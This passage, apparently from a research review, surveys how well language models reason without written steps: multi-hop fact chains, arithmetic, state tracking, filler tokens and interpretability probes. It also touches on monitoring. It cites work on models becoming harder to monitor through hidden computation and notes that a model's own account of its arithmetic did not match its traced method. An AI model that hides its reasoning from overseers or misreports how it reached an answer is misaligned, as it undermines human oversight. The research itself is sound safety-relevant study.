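When Liang and Pan divided by the prime 41 instead, no multiplier erased any information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Results on a second task, without arithmetic, also depended on whether the operations merged different states or kept them distinct. Shuffling cups always keeps them distinct, so it offers no such shortcut. Yet the task with 41, like the one with three cups, can in principle be solved by a shallow method, which training again failed to produce.

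### From small models to large ones

He and colleagues also gave their shuffling problem to Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that can write out long reasoning. They disguised the 60 shuffles as rotations of an object with 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North". The prompt listed the rotations in order and included a table showing where each rotation leads from every orientation. The model had to name the final orientation.

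With up to 2,048 tokens of written steps, the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, got 62 per cent right for four rotations, 29 per cent for eight and 4 per cent for 16. When He and colleagues replaced the steps with filler tokens or allowed none, no version got more than 3 per cent right at any length.

These failures do not show that the models had too few layers, because accuracy without written steps was equally low when the table came from one of the control tasks that a shallow circuit can solve. He and colleagues had expected the models to keep their accuracy on these tasks. With written steps, the models also worked through the controls one rotation at a time.

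A two-layer model trained from scratch could track eight shuffles, while a 32-billion-parameter model could not follow four without writing out its steps. A model's layers have to handle more than a task's serial depth. The large model also had to read an unfamiliar table from the prompt, match names several tokens long and use whatever general method its training had produced, whereas the small model had trained on about 1.5 million lists of shuffles and had a single token for each shuffle.

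Success in a small model is more informative about large models than failure is. If two layers can multiply four-digit numbers, a larger transformer has enough depth to do it, although it may not have learned the method. If a small model fails, a larger one may still succeed because it has more parameters, easier examples to learn from first, or targets for the intermediate results. Yao's models, which had to learn every combination of relations from questions in a few fixed templates, needed two million four-hop questions. Nobody knows how many a model would need if it had read about the same people and places in many different contexts.

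## Large models tested without written steps

Large language models are trained on text that mentions real people, places and numbers in far more contexts than the invented facts used to train small models. But experimenters rarely know what was in a large model's training data, and they can't always see what the model does before it answers. Both problems can make a direct answer look better than it is.

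### How researchers obtain a direct answer

The simplest method is to tell the model to answer immediately. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) did this with 13 large models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They turned off the setting that lets a model reason first and showed each model ten example questions, each followed only by its answer. Where the provider allowed it, they also "prefilled" the reply, starting it with "Answer:" so that the model had to give the answer next.

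Instructions alone often fail to stop models from writing out their reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues asked two Anthropic models to count before answering, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning in about 60 per cent of its replies and Opus 4.6 in about 90 per cent. Discarding those replies can inflate scores, because models write out reasoning more often on hard questions and the remaining replies come from easier ones. On one arithmetic test, Opus 4.5 scored 67 per cent on the remaining replies, but only 57 or 58 per cent when prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply for it) had almost eliminated the reasoning. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't accept prefilled replies, so their scores may be too high.

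A score can also be too low because the model doesn't recognise what kind of reply the test requires. Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model, got no four-digit multiplications right without examples and 90.6 per cent right with ten examples. Apparently the same model, run through a commercial service, scored 99.3 per cent on the same problems.

Questions about facts have their own leak, because the model may already know the final answer without going through the intermediate one.

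### Early tests with two facts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then recall which country hosted that year. But it may instead associate Johansson directly with the United States, because the two names often appear together, or guess a country that often comes up. Yang and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the questions in an earlier test were open to such shortcuts.

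For their own test, they kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. They tested 41 models. For each model, they excluded questions it might answer correctly without the first item, and counted only those for which it got both separate facts right.

The best models answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when the intermediate item was a country, but only about 6 per cent when it was a year. The country figure is based on far fewer questions (166 in the full set, compared with 6,975 for years). Larger models were only slightly better. Writing out the steps greatly raised accuracy and made it more even across question types. A person who knows the facts can hold either a country or a year as one item in working memory, so memory load can't explain such a large difference.

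Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They trained four existing models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 different wordings. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For another 243, it included only the separate facts, and they tested whether the models could combine them.

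All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them with written steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. If a model stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, it finds Hay too late to look up Hay's birthplace. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so this can't explain complete failure. Balesni and colleagues trained one model to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second, and accuracy did not improve.

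The model did sometimes succeed when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about other people. It also sometimes succeeded when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly, although it could state the real second fact only about 65 per cent of the time.

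Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may produce "Hay" as the answer to one look-up in a form that doesn't suit the next look-up, which starts from "Hay". Writing the name would solve this, because it would re-enter the model as input. They can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference, and they warn that artificial training can make models look less capable than they are and memorised answers can make them look more capable.

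### Longer chains of real facts

By 2026 the best models could chain three real facts some of the time. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests of this by Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who questioned OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth.

Greenblatt started with questions whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. That number was then used to pick out a second fact, such as which US state was the first, second or later to join the union, or who won a prize in that year of the twentieth century. Some questions added a third step, asking for the state's flower or the winner's date of birth. For example, one asked for the flower of the state whose number in the order of joining is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the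 goldenrod.

Greenblatt chose combinations that people are unlikely to have written about, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct. Where there are two figures, the second is for questions followed by filler tokens, which were the numbers from 1 to 300.

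| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best result) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17, 31 | 5, 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46, 60 | 18, 34 |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5.

Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt prefilled its replies, limited them to 20 tokens and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. The model could still have written out reasoning that the service did not return, but Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated its scores at a little under 10 per cent. The failure on four hops supports this low estimate, because hidden written steps should have helped there too.

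Greenblatt then gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of every prize year and its winner. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers to follow at least three hops. Its difficulty is mainly in recalling facts it learned in training and using each one to recall the next. The tables also make each hop simpler, because the model only has to match a string of text and copy the entry beside it.

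The version with tables would probably take a person more effort, because they would have to search long lists, while someone who knew the facts would only have to recall them in turn. In both versions, they would hold about one result in mind at a time.

### A chain of facts or a sum of facts

Greenblatt also asked models to add the answers to several unrelated questions. This tests the number of items separately from the length of a chain, because the model can retrieve all the facts at once and only the addition has to come afterward.

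In 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao proposed two questions that language models might still fail to answer directly by 2026. The first asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right in all 128 attempts. The second asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80 per cent of the time with filler tokens and 20 per cent without.

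Larger sets of similar questions gave the same pattern. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent of the two-fact sums right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 per cent with filler tokens. When the models also had to name the element with that atomic number, accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 36.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The extra step doesn't require the model to remember anything more, and a person who has learned the periodic table would find it trivial, but it can't begin until the addition has finished.

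Models were also better at adding *N* facts than at following *N* hops, though the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. With six facts, where the median total was 288, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total about three-quarters of the time. Its totals for some sums were too low on average, perhaps because it left out a number. Models therefore do have trouble with many items at once, but they can approximate the sum of six facts, while they almost always fail to follow four hops.

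For a person, the sum is if anything harder than the chain. They would have to do five additions and remember the running total while recalling each new fact. In a chain, each fact replaces the one before, so they would only have to remember the latest one.

### Multiplication and nested arithmetic

Baherwani and colleagues gave their 13 models 1,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply, and 1,000 problems with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example of a nested problem is ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, where "mod" means the remainder after division. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct for some of the models when no filler tokens were added.

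| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (no prefilling) | 98.5 | 99.8 |

Few people could do the multiplications reliably in their heads, given how often Han's participants went wrong even with two-digit numbers. A person who can see a nested expression works outwards from the innermost brackets and usually has to remember one or two partial results, although some can be long numbers. Every model in the table except GPT-5.5 did much better on the multiplications than on the nested expressions.

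The proofs suggest a reason. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length, whereas evaluating each bracket requires the result of the one inside it. Multiplication also has a small advantage in these tests because a product of seven or eight digits usually takes several tokens to write, which gives the model several forward passes.

Serial depth doesn't explain every failure, however. According to Baherwani and colleagues, most models get more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right without reasoning, but even the strongest fail at five-digit ones. The longer numbers raise the count of digit products from 9 to 25, which a fixed-depth circuit can handle. Probably the models either learned a method that works only for short numbers or can't compute so many products accurately at once. Balesni and colleagues cite a similar 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that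 transformers did much worse on some multi-step problems as the problems became more complex.

GPT-5.5 is the exception to the pattern, as the only model to score above 62 per cent on the nested problems, but its result is hard to interpret. It does not accept prefilled replies, so some of its answers may have followed reasoning or come from an easier selection of problems. Baherwani and colleagues also could not control how each company ran its models, and they advise against using the scores as a ranking.

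The contrast between shallow and serial arithmetic is clearer in an older model, GPT-3.5. After extra training on direct answers, it learned to add about 50 numbers and had not reached a limit. When additions and multiplications alternated, as in "add 3, multiply by 4, add 2", it managed only about five operations, even with operands no larger than five. A person doing either task in their head keeps track of one running result.

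### Values that change step by step

The chained equations that Brauer and colleagues used are a simple form of state tracking with program variables. A problem might set *ab* to 51 and *da* to 2*ab* − 21, and ask for 3*da* − 79. A person works through 102, 81 and 243 to reach 164, and can forget each number once they have the next. Without written steps, two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, got 31 per cent and 18 per cent right, respectively. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also got 31 per cent when it had to answer directly.

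By contrast, Baherwani and colleagues found that most of their models could count the different variables in a short piece of code almost perfectly. A person who doesn't mark the page has to remember which names they have already counted, so the load on working memory grows with the number of variables. The model can compare each name with the earlier ones in parallel.

GPT-3.5 also learned a task similar to tracking a ball under shuffled cups. The prompt gave a table that mapped each number from 1 to 30 to another number, and the model had to start at one number and follow the table for a given number of steps. After training on 900 examples, it could follow up to six steps, with accuracy falling gradually as the number of steps grew. At seven steps it did no better than trivial guessing. A person looking at the table could follow it for as long as they kept their place.

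But GPT-3.5 could not follow two such chains for two steps each and add the results, even when the tables had only six numbers. This is evidence against the idea that transformers without written steps fail only because of depth. The two chains can be followed in parallel, so the task needs only three dependent steps, half as many as the model managed with a single table. However, OpenAI's training service may have changed the model too little to bring out an ability it had, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models.

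Qwen3 failed almost completely on He's disguised shuffles when it could not write out its steps, so the chained equations are not the hardest form of state tracking for large models.

### Accuracy by number of steps in ordinary benchmarks

Artificial tasks let researchers control the number of steps but may not resemble the questions people usually ask. Kurtulush instead sorted existing test questions by the estimated number of steps each one needs, using GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Three open models answered each question twice, once with written steps and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and once directly, with a limit of 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH.

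The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

| Test and condition | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, when the model answers without writing out its steps, accuracy stays the same up to three steps and then drops sharply. Accuracy hardly falls on longer problems when the model does write out its steps, which suggests that the drop isn't caused by something else that makes longer problems harder. A person solving a problem mentally with the text on paper usually needs to remember only a few totals, so a fifth step mainly takes more time.

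The step counts are rough because Kurtulush counted calculator operations for GSM8K and equations for MATH, which measure the total number of steps and not how many depend on one another. Only 14 GSM8K problems had seven or more steps, so the 7.1 per cent accuracy on that group is one correct answer. Written steps also give the model far more total computation, and this design can't separate the effect of that from the benefit of extra depth.

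Because the models could have seen the questions in training, Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with different names and numbers. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 39.9 to 30.4 per cent when it answered directly and from 93.8 to 90.1 per cent when it wrote out its steps. Memorisation may have helped its direct answers a little, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two conditions.

Kurtulush also reports that HumanEval scores fall from 28.6 per cent in the shallowest group of problems to zero at a depth of four to six. Weighted by the number of problems in each group, these figures give an overall direct score of about 16 per cent, which doesn't match the 62.2 per cent Kurtulush reports. The HumanEval answers also weren't direct in the usual sense, because each answer is a program written line by line, for which the direct condition allowed 256 tokens.

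On two multiple-choice tests, which mostly ask for knowledge, written steps raised scores by 0 to 4.6 percentage points. These questions may need little serial computation, but the models could also have learned many of the answers because the questions are so widely available.

### Why filler tokens and repeated questions help

In 2023 researchers replaced models' written reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit, but recent large models do gain from meaningless text without being trained to use it. When Brauer and colleagues put dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent on the chained equations and from 54 to about 72 per cent on adding a given number to a recalled fact. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score by 10 points on multiplication and 11 on nested arithmetic.

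Repeating the question can work as well as filler. Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts rose from 64.7 to 84.7 per cent when the prompt contained the question five times and no solved examples.

The position of the filler matters because the model can't attend to later text. It processes the first words of a question without information about how the question ends, but every position after the question can use all of it from the first layer onwards. With filler, several positions can therefore process the complete question in parallel, for instance by retrieving different facts, and the final position can combine the results. When the question is repeated, each word of the second copy can use all of the first. Consistent with this, filler placed before the question gave little or no benefit in either set of experiments.

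None of these positions adds a layer. The dots are the same for every question, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written number would.

Filler dots almost doubled DeepSeek V3's score even on equations that form a single chain. The model must already have had enough layers for many of these problems but used them unreliably. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared at the same successive depths with filler as without it, but were spread over many positions. Extra positions can help a model use its depth better until the chain becomes too long for its layers. Beyond that point, filler can't replace written steps, as He and colleagues proved for long enough inputs.

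Filler can also help without doing parallel work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question or other earlier text, and Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler on multiplication without examples. The filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed at the final position.

The kind of filler also matters, and its effect varies by model. Lists of animals or fruit reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6 per cent to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Some models, such as GLM-5, did not gain significantly from counting. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions from spaces, dots and similar characters, mostly in smaller models, but large losses when the filler was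 a token normally used as padding.

Saying irrelevant words has the reverse effect on people because it disrupts rehearsal, as in Furst and Hitch's experiment. A silent pause would give a person time for more steps, but a row of dots only gives a model more places to do the same steps.

### Models released since mid-2026

Models have improved more slowly at answering directly than at working with written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person typically takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Other researchers had found that this length doubled every 182 days for software tasks with written steps. Redwood Research found that doubling took about twice as long for direct answers, with individual subjects ranging from 246 to 387 days. The two rates diverged after GPT-4, when most improvements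 came from written reasoning. Some questions test recall of facts, so the measure doesn't capture reasoning alone.

A more recent result suggests a sudden jump. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The equivalent for earlier models the institute tested was at most about six minutes.

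At one doubling a year, going from six minutes to 40 would take nearly three years, though Redwood Research used a different set of tasks. OpenAI also reportedly runs Astra's layers in loops, which would give it more depth for each token. The extra depth could explain part of the jump, but so could better training, and the comparison can't separate the two.

A problem that takes a student 40 minutes does not necessarily require a chain of steps almost seven times as long as one that takes six minutes. The student may spend half an hour trying ideas that fail before finding a solution with only a few steps. If Astra identifies the right idea immediately, its layers have to carry out only those few steps.

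## Measurements of what happens inside the layers

A test score shows whether a model can answer without written steps, but not whether it takes the same steps as a person. To find out, researchers examine the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In probing, they train a small separate model to predict a value, such as a running total, from the numbers in one layer. If the prediction works, the value is present in that layer, but the large model may not be using it. Patching tests whether the model uses what a layer contains, as Li, Guo and Andreas explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy numbers from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position. If the answer changes, the model relies on those numbers, though the test does not show how it computed them. Circuit tracing tries to map a whole computation. Researchers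 replace parts of the model with units that respond to recognisable concepts, then trace how those units influence each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got satisfying insight from this method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those maps captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The maps describe the replacement model, so they are hypotheses until researchers check them by intervening in the original.

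### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path combines a value near 36 with a value near 60 and estimates that the sum is near 92. Another path uses only the last digits and retrieves the fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is good enough to pick out 95.

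Haiku adds using two paths that run at the same time and pass no carry between them, whereas a person doing column addition can't finish the tens until they have carried the 1 from 6 + 9.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do it by a separate process. A model asked for its method is therefore likely to describe the one that people teach.

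*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three models with six to eight billion parameters represent numbers when adding two numbers below 100. Each model represents a number as a position on several circles and along a line. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, so numbers that differ by *T* share a position. The main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 17, for example, is at position 1 on the circle with period 2, position 2 on the one with period 5, position 7 on the one with period 10 and position 17 on the one with period 100.

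To add *b*, the model in effect turns each circle by 2π*b*/*T*. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 moves nine places from 6, passing zero and stopping at 5. This gives the correct last digit without a carry, and each circle turns independently of the others. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests why the model uses several apparently redundant circles. Positions on a large circle are imprecise, so 17 is hard to tell from 16 or 18, and the smaller circles identify the exact number. Haiku's combination of a rough size and an exact last digit looks similar.

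Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to check that the circles matter. They replaced a model's internal values for numbers with a reconstruction from only the circles and the line, which restored the right answer about 86 per cent as strongly as the original values. The reconstruction worked less well for integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, so models probably store something else about numbers too. The interpretation is also disputed. Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons rather than a single algorithm.

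In GPT-J, an older open model with 28 layers, the steps of addition followed a fairly clear order. Attention moved the two numbers to the final position mostly in layers 9 to 14, layers 14 to 18 formed the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned that sum into a choice of token. Adding two numbers takes a practised adult a second or two, but it occupies most of the network's layers.

### Six months after August

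A person asked which month is six months after August may count through the months, which takes six dependent steps and requires keeping both the current month and the count in mind. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition takes place in layer 18 of 32, where the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, also handle weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums.

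The best evidence comes from moving the intermediate result to another problem. When the researchers copied the relevant numbers from the question about August into an unrelated addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, the model gave the transplanted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never answered with a month.

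This also showed where some wrong answers came from. In 63 per cent of the cases where the model named the wrong month, the transplant still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for the month twenty months after October. In those cases the model had done the addition but failed to convert the sum into a month, a step for which only the layers above 18 remain.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answer by rotating the circles, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. Other parts of the model probably also contribute to the sum.

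### The order of facts in a chain

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to identify Texas before it can use Texas to find Austin. Information only moves up the layers, so the first fact should appear in an earlier layer than the second. Lindsey and colleagues found this chain in Haiku. When they suppressed the model's units for Texas and activated those for California, its output changed to Sacramento. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the chain, so a model can reach a single correct answer partly by reasoning and partly by association.

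The chain fails if the model finds Texas too late to look up its capital. Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that many failures on two-hop questions began with a late first hop, according to *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Biran's team copied the numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the model again, which corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, according to Brauer and colleagues. Writing out a step also sends its result through the early layers again. Late arrival can't be the whole explanation, though, because Balesni and colleagues trained a model to store the first-hop facts in earlier layers and saw no improvement.

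Longer chains don't fit the expected order so well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined two- to four-hop questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They took the numbers at one position and layer, inserted them into a different prompt, and looked at which names the model then produced. For numbers taken from the end of the question, the table gives the average first layer at which Llama 3 8B produced each result in the chain.

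| Length of chain | 1st result | 2nd result | 3rd result | 4th result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 11.8 | 10.1 | | |
| 3 hops | 17.8 | 15.3 | 4.6 | |
| 4 hops | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

The final answer, shown in the last column, is the earliest to appear in every row. This order makes sense for two hops, because the first result was already readable at layer 4.6 at an earlier position, where the question names its subject. For four hops, however, the first result appeared at that position only at layer 5.6, after the final answer had become readable at the end of the question.

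Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the whole question, in parallel with the chain. They tested how much this recall matters by disrupting the early layers at the end of the question. This did more damage than disrupting the subject in GPT-J, but much less in the stronger Llama model.

An answer that is readable at layer 4 may be a good guess that later layers confirm. The choice of questions makes this more likely. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41 per cent of the four-hop questions for which it could recall every separate fact. Far stronger models were at or near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, which he designed to defeat guessing. Yao's small models, trained on invented people, resolved their hops in order. So the inversion probably means that a question can be answered by a shortcut. It is weak evidence that models can carry out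 a chain's steps in reverse, and only two fairly small models have been tested.

### How trained models follow shuffled objects

Li and colleagues investigated which methods small models learn for tracking shuffles. They trained models on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five objects to give the arrangement after every shuffle. A model that updated a running arrangement would track one more shuffle with each layer, whereas a model that combined shuffles in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, would track twice as many with each layer.

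Probing and patching both gave evidence for the tree method. The maximum list length at which a layer held the correct arrangement grew roughly exponentially with depth, and Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating.

About half the models built on GPT-2 learned a variant of the tree method. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a tree to choose among the rest. Models that used the plain tree usually did better on longer lists. Which method a model learned could depend only on the order of its training examples, although training it to distinguish odd from even first made the variant more likely. For three objects, a fixed-depth method can solve the entire problem, but no model learned it.

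A tree would produce these patterns, but Li and colleagues caution that the patterns do not prove every detail of the method. The models in He's study also gained less from extra layers than a clean tree would allow. It is unknown whether a large language model does anything similar when it reads a story in which a ball moves between cups.

### Reading values from filler tokens

Brauer and colleagues, who showed that rows of dots can raise a model's accuracy, also examined what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute at the dots. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into tokens to the activations in its middle layers. For a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first atomic number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

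When the answer was wrong, the model's layers usually still contained both atomic numbers but not their sum, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them. Hitch's participants, by contrast, tended to lose numbers before they could add them.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the values at the dots by replacing them with values from another question, which added the same number to a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible output tokens, and it became the output in 13 per cent of cases. When a question used two facts, the researchers could identify which dots held one of them. Replacing the values at just 12 positions had 93 per cent of the effect of replacing them all. On the chained equations, a replacement changed about a third of the answers, but mostly to some other wrong number.

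The intermediate values could also be identified without knowing them in advance. An automatic procedure ranked them among its top two candidates in 35 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the task and model. When another language model interpreted the top 50 candidates, the figure rose to between 82 and 94 per cent. The interpreter relied partly on words such as the names of elements, and it brought no improvement on the equations, which contain no such words. Every task had an intermediate result that fits in a word or number, and neither model had an incentive to conceal it, so a plan or an intention might be much harder to read.

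### How much of the depth models use

A model that uses only some of its layers to compute intermediate results can follow a shorter chain of steps than it could if it used all of them. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected the token the model was about to produce, but had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the choice of the next token.

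The researchers then tested whether harder questions rely on later layers. The average depth of the influential layers did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. Deeper models also seemed to spread the same computation over more layers, with each layer doing less, rather than use the extra layers for further steps. When the researchers predicted the activations of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one, each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative position.

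That conclusion may be too strong. The test used only 20 questions at each level of difficulty, and it measured effects on later tokens, so it could miss a chain that ends in the token being produced. Models that the same team trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, which suggests that the failure to do so comes from ordinary training rather than the architecture.

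*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner test, in which the model read a story stating a chain of two to ten family relations and then completed a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with one word. In several of the larger models, answers to short chains began to emerge a few layers before answers to long ones. With longer chains, models also started combining information from different parts of the story at earlier layers. The effect was limited in ordinary models and clearer in models trained further on the task. In all of them, words for relatives became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

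*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures the share of layers in use. One of its measures is the layer where the network switches from overwriting its earlier results to strengthening them. Another is the layer where the logit lens prediction has moved more than halfway to the final one, and another is the layer where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five. The table gives the results as a percentage of all layers, for versions of Qwen2.5 answering school-level word problems.

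| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Halfway to prediction | Leading tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75 | 82 | 86 |
| 7B | 28 | 75 | 93 | 96 |
| 14B | 48 | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| 32B | 64 | 73 | 92 | 95 |

The choice of measure affects the share more than the size of the model does. The share did not rise consistently with harder problems or with training a model to write long chains of thought, so the benefit of that training seems to come from the written steps and not from better use of each forward pass. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports layer-removal experiments in which retrieval depended most on early layers, while reasoning needed the middle and deep ones. A share measured on one task may therefore not apply to another.

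These studies suggest that models form most of their intermediate results in the first half to three-quarters of their layers. For a model with 60 layers, such as DeepSeek V3, that would be the first 30 to 45. Llama 3.1 8B took about four layers to bring two numbers together and add them, and GPT-J took about ten. If other steps take about as many layers, which nobody has established, 30 to 45 layers would have room for three to eleven dependent steps. This estimate is very rough and combines results from different models, but it is much closer to the short chains that models manage in direct answers than either the number of layers or the thousands of operations on the longest path through the network.

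## The same tests given to people and to models

If a model's main limit is the number of dependent steps its layers can carry out, it should do much better than people on tests that mainly require storage. Most results from psychologists' standard tests of this kind agree with that prediction, but on one well-known test, many models get worse in much the same way as people do.

### Digit spans and other tests of storage

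In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), De Langis, Park and colleagues gave tests designed for people to six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They worded each test in 30 ways, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The human scores in the last column are approximate because the researchers estimated them from published studies.

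| Test | Range for the models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100 | 0 |
| Reversing 15 digits | 0–83 | 0 |
| Operation span | 92–99 | 53 |
| Reading span | 66–98 | 48 |
| 2-back | 68–89 | 91 |
| 3-back | 67–85 | 75 |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | About 40–60 | 95 |
| Card sorting | 12–52 | 77 |

In the operation span test, a person checks a series of equations and remembers an item that follows each one. The reading span test uses sentences instead of equations, and the items are words. Both tests interrupt rehearsal, which people, unlike models, depend on to remember the items.

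In an earlier version of the study, de Langis and colleagues reported a forward digit span of more than 50 for the models and a backward span of 11 to 20 for most of them. Both are longer than the human norms of seven and five, but reversing the list shortens the models' span by more than half and people's by only about 30 per cent.

Serial depth can't explain this drop, because each digit of a reversed list is still a copy of one digit in the prompt. To find that digit, the model could look for the one it has just written and copy the digit to its left, but a list of 15 digits must contain repeats, so it can copy from the wrong place. Models have probably also seen far more forward copying than reversal in training. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

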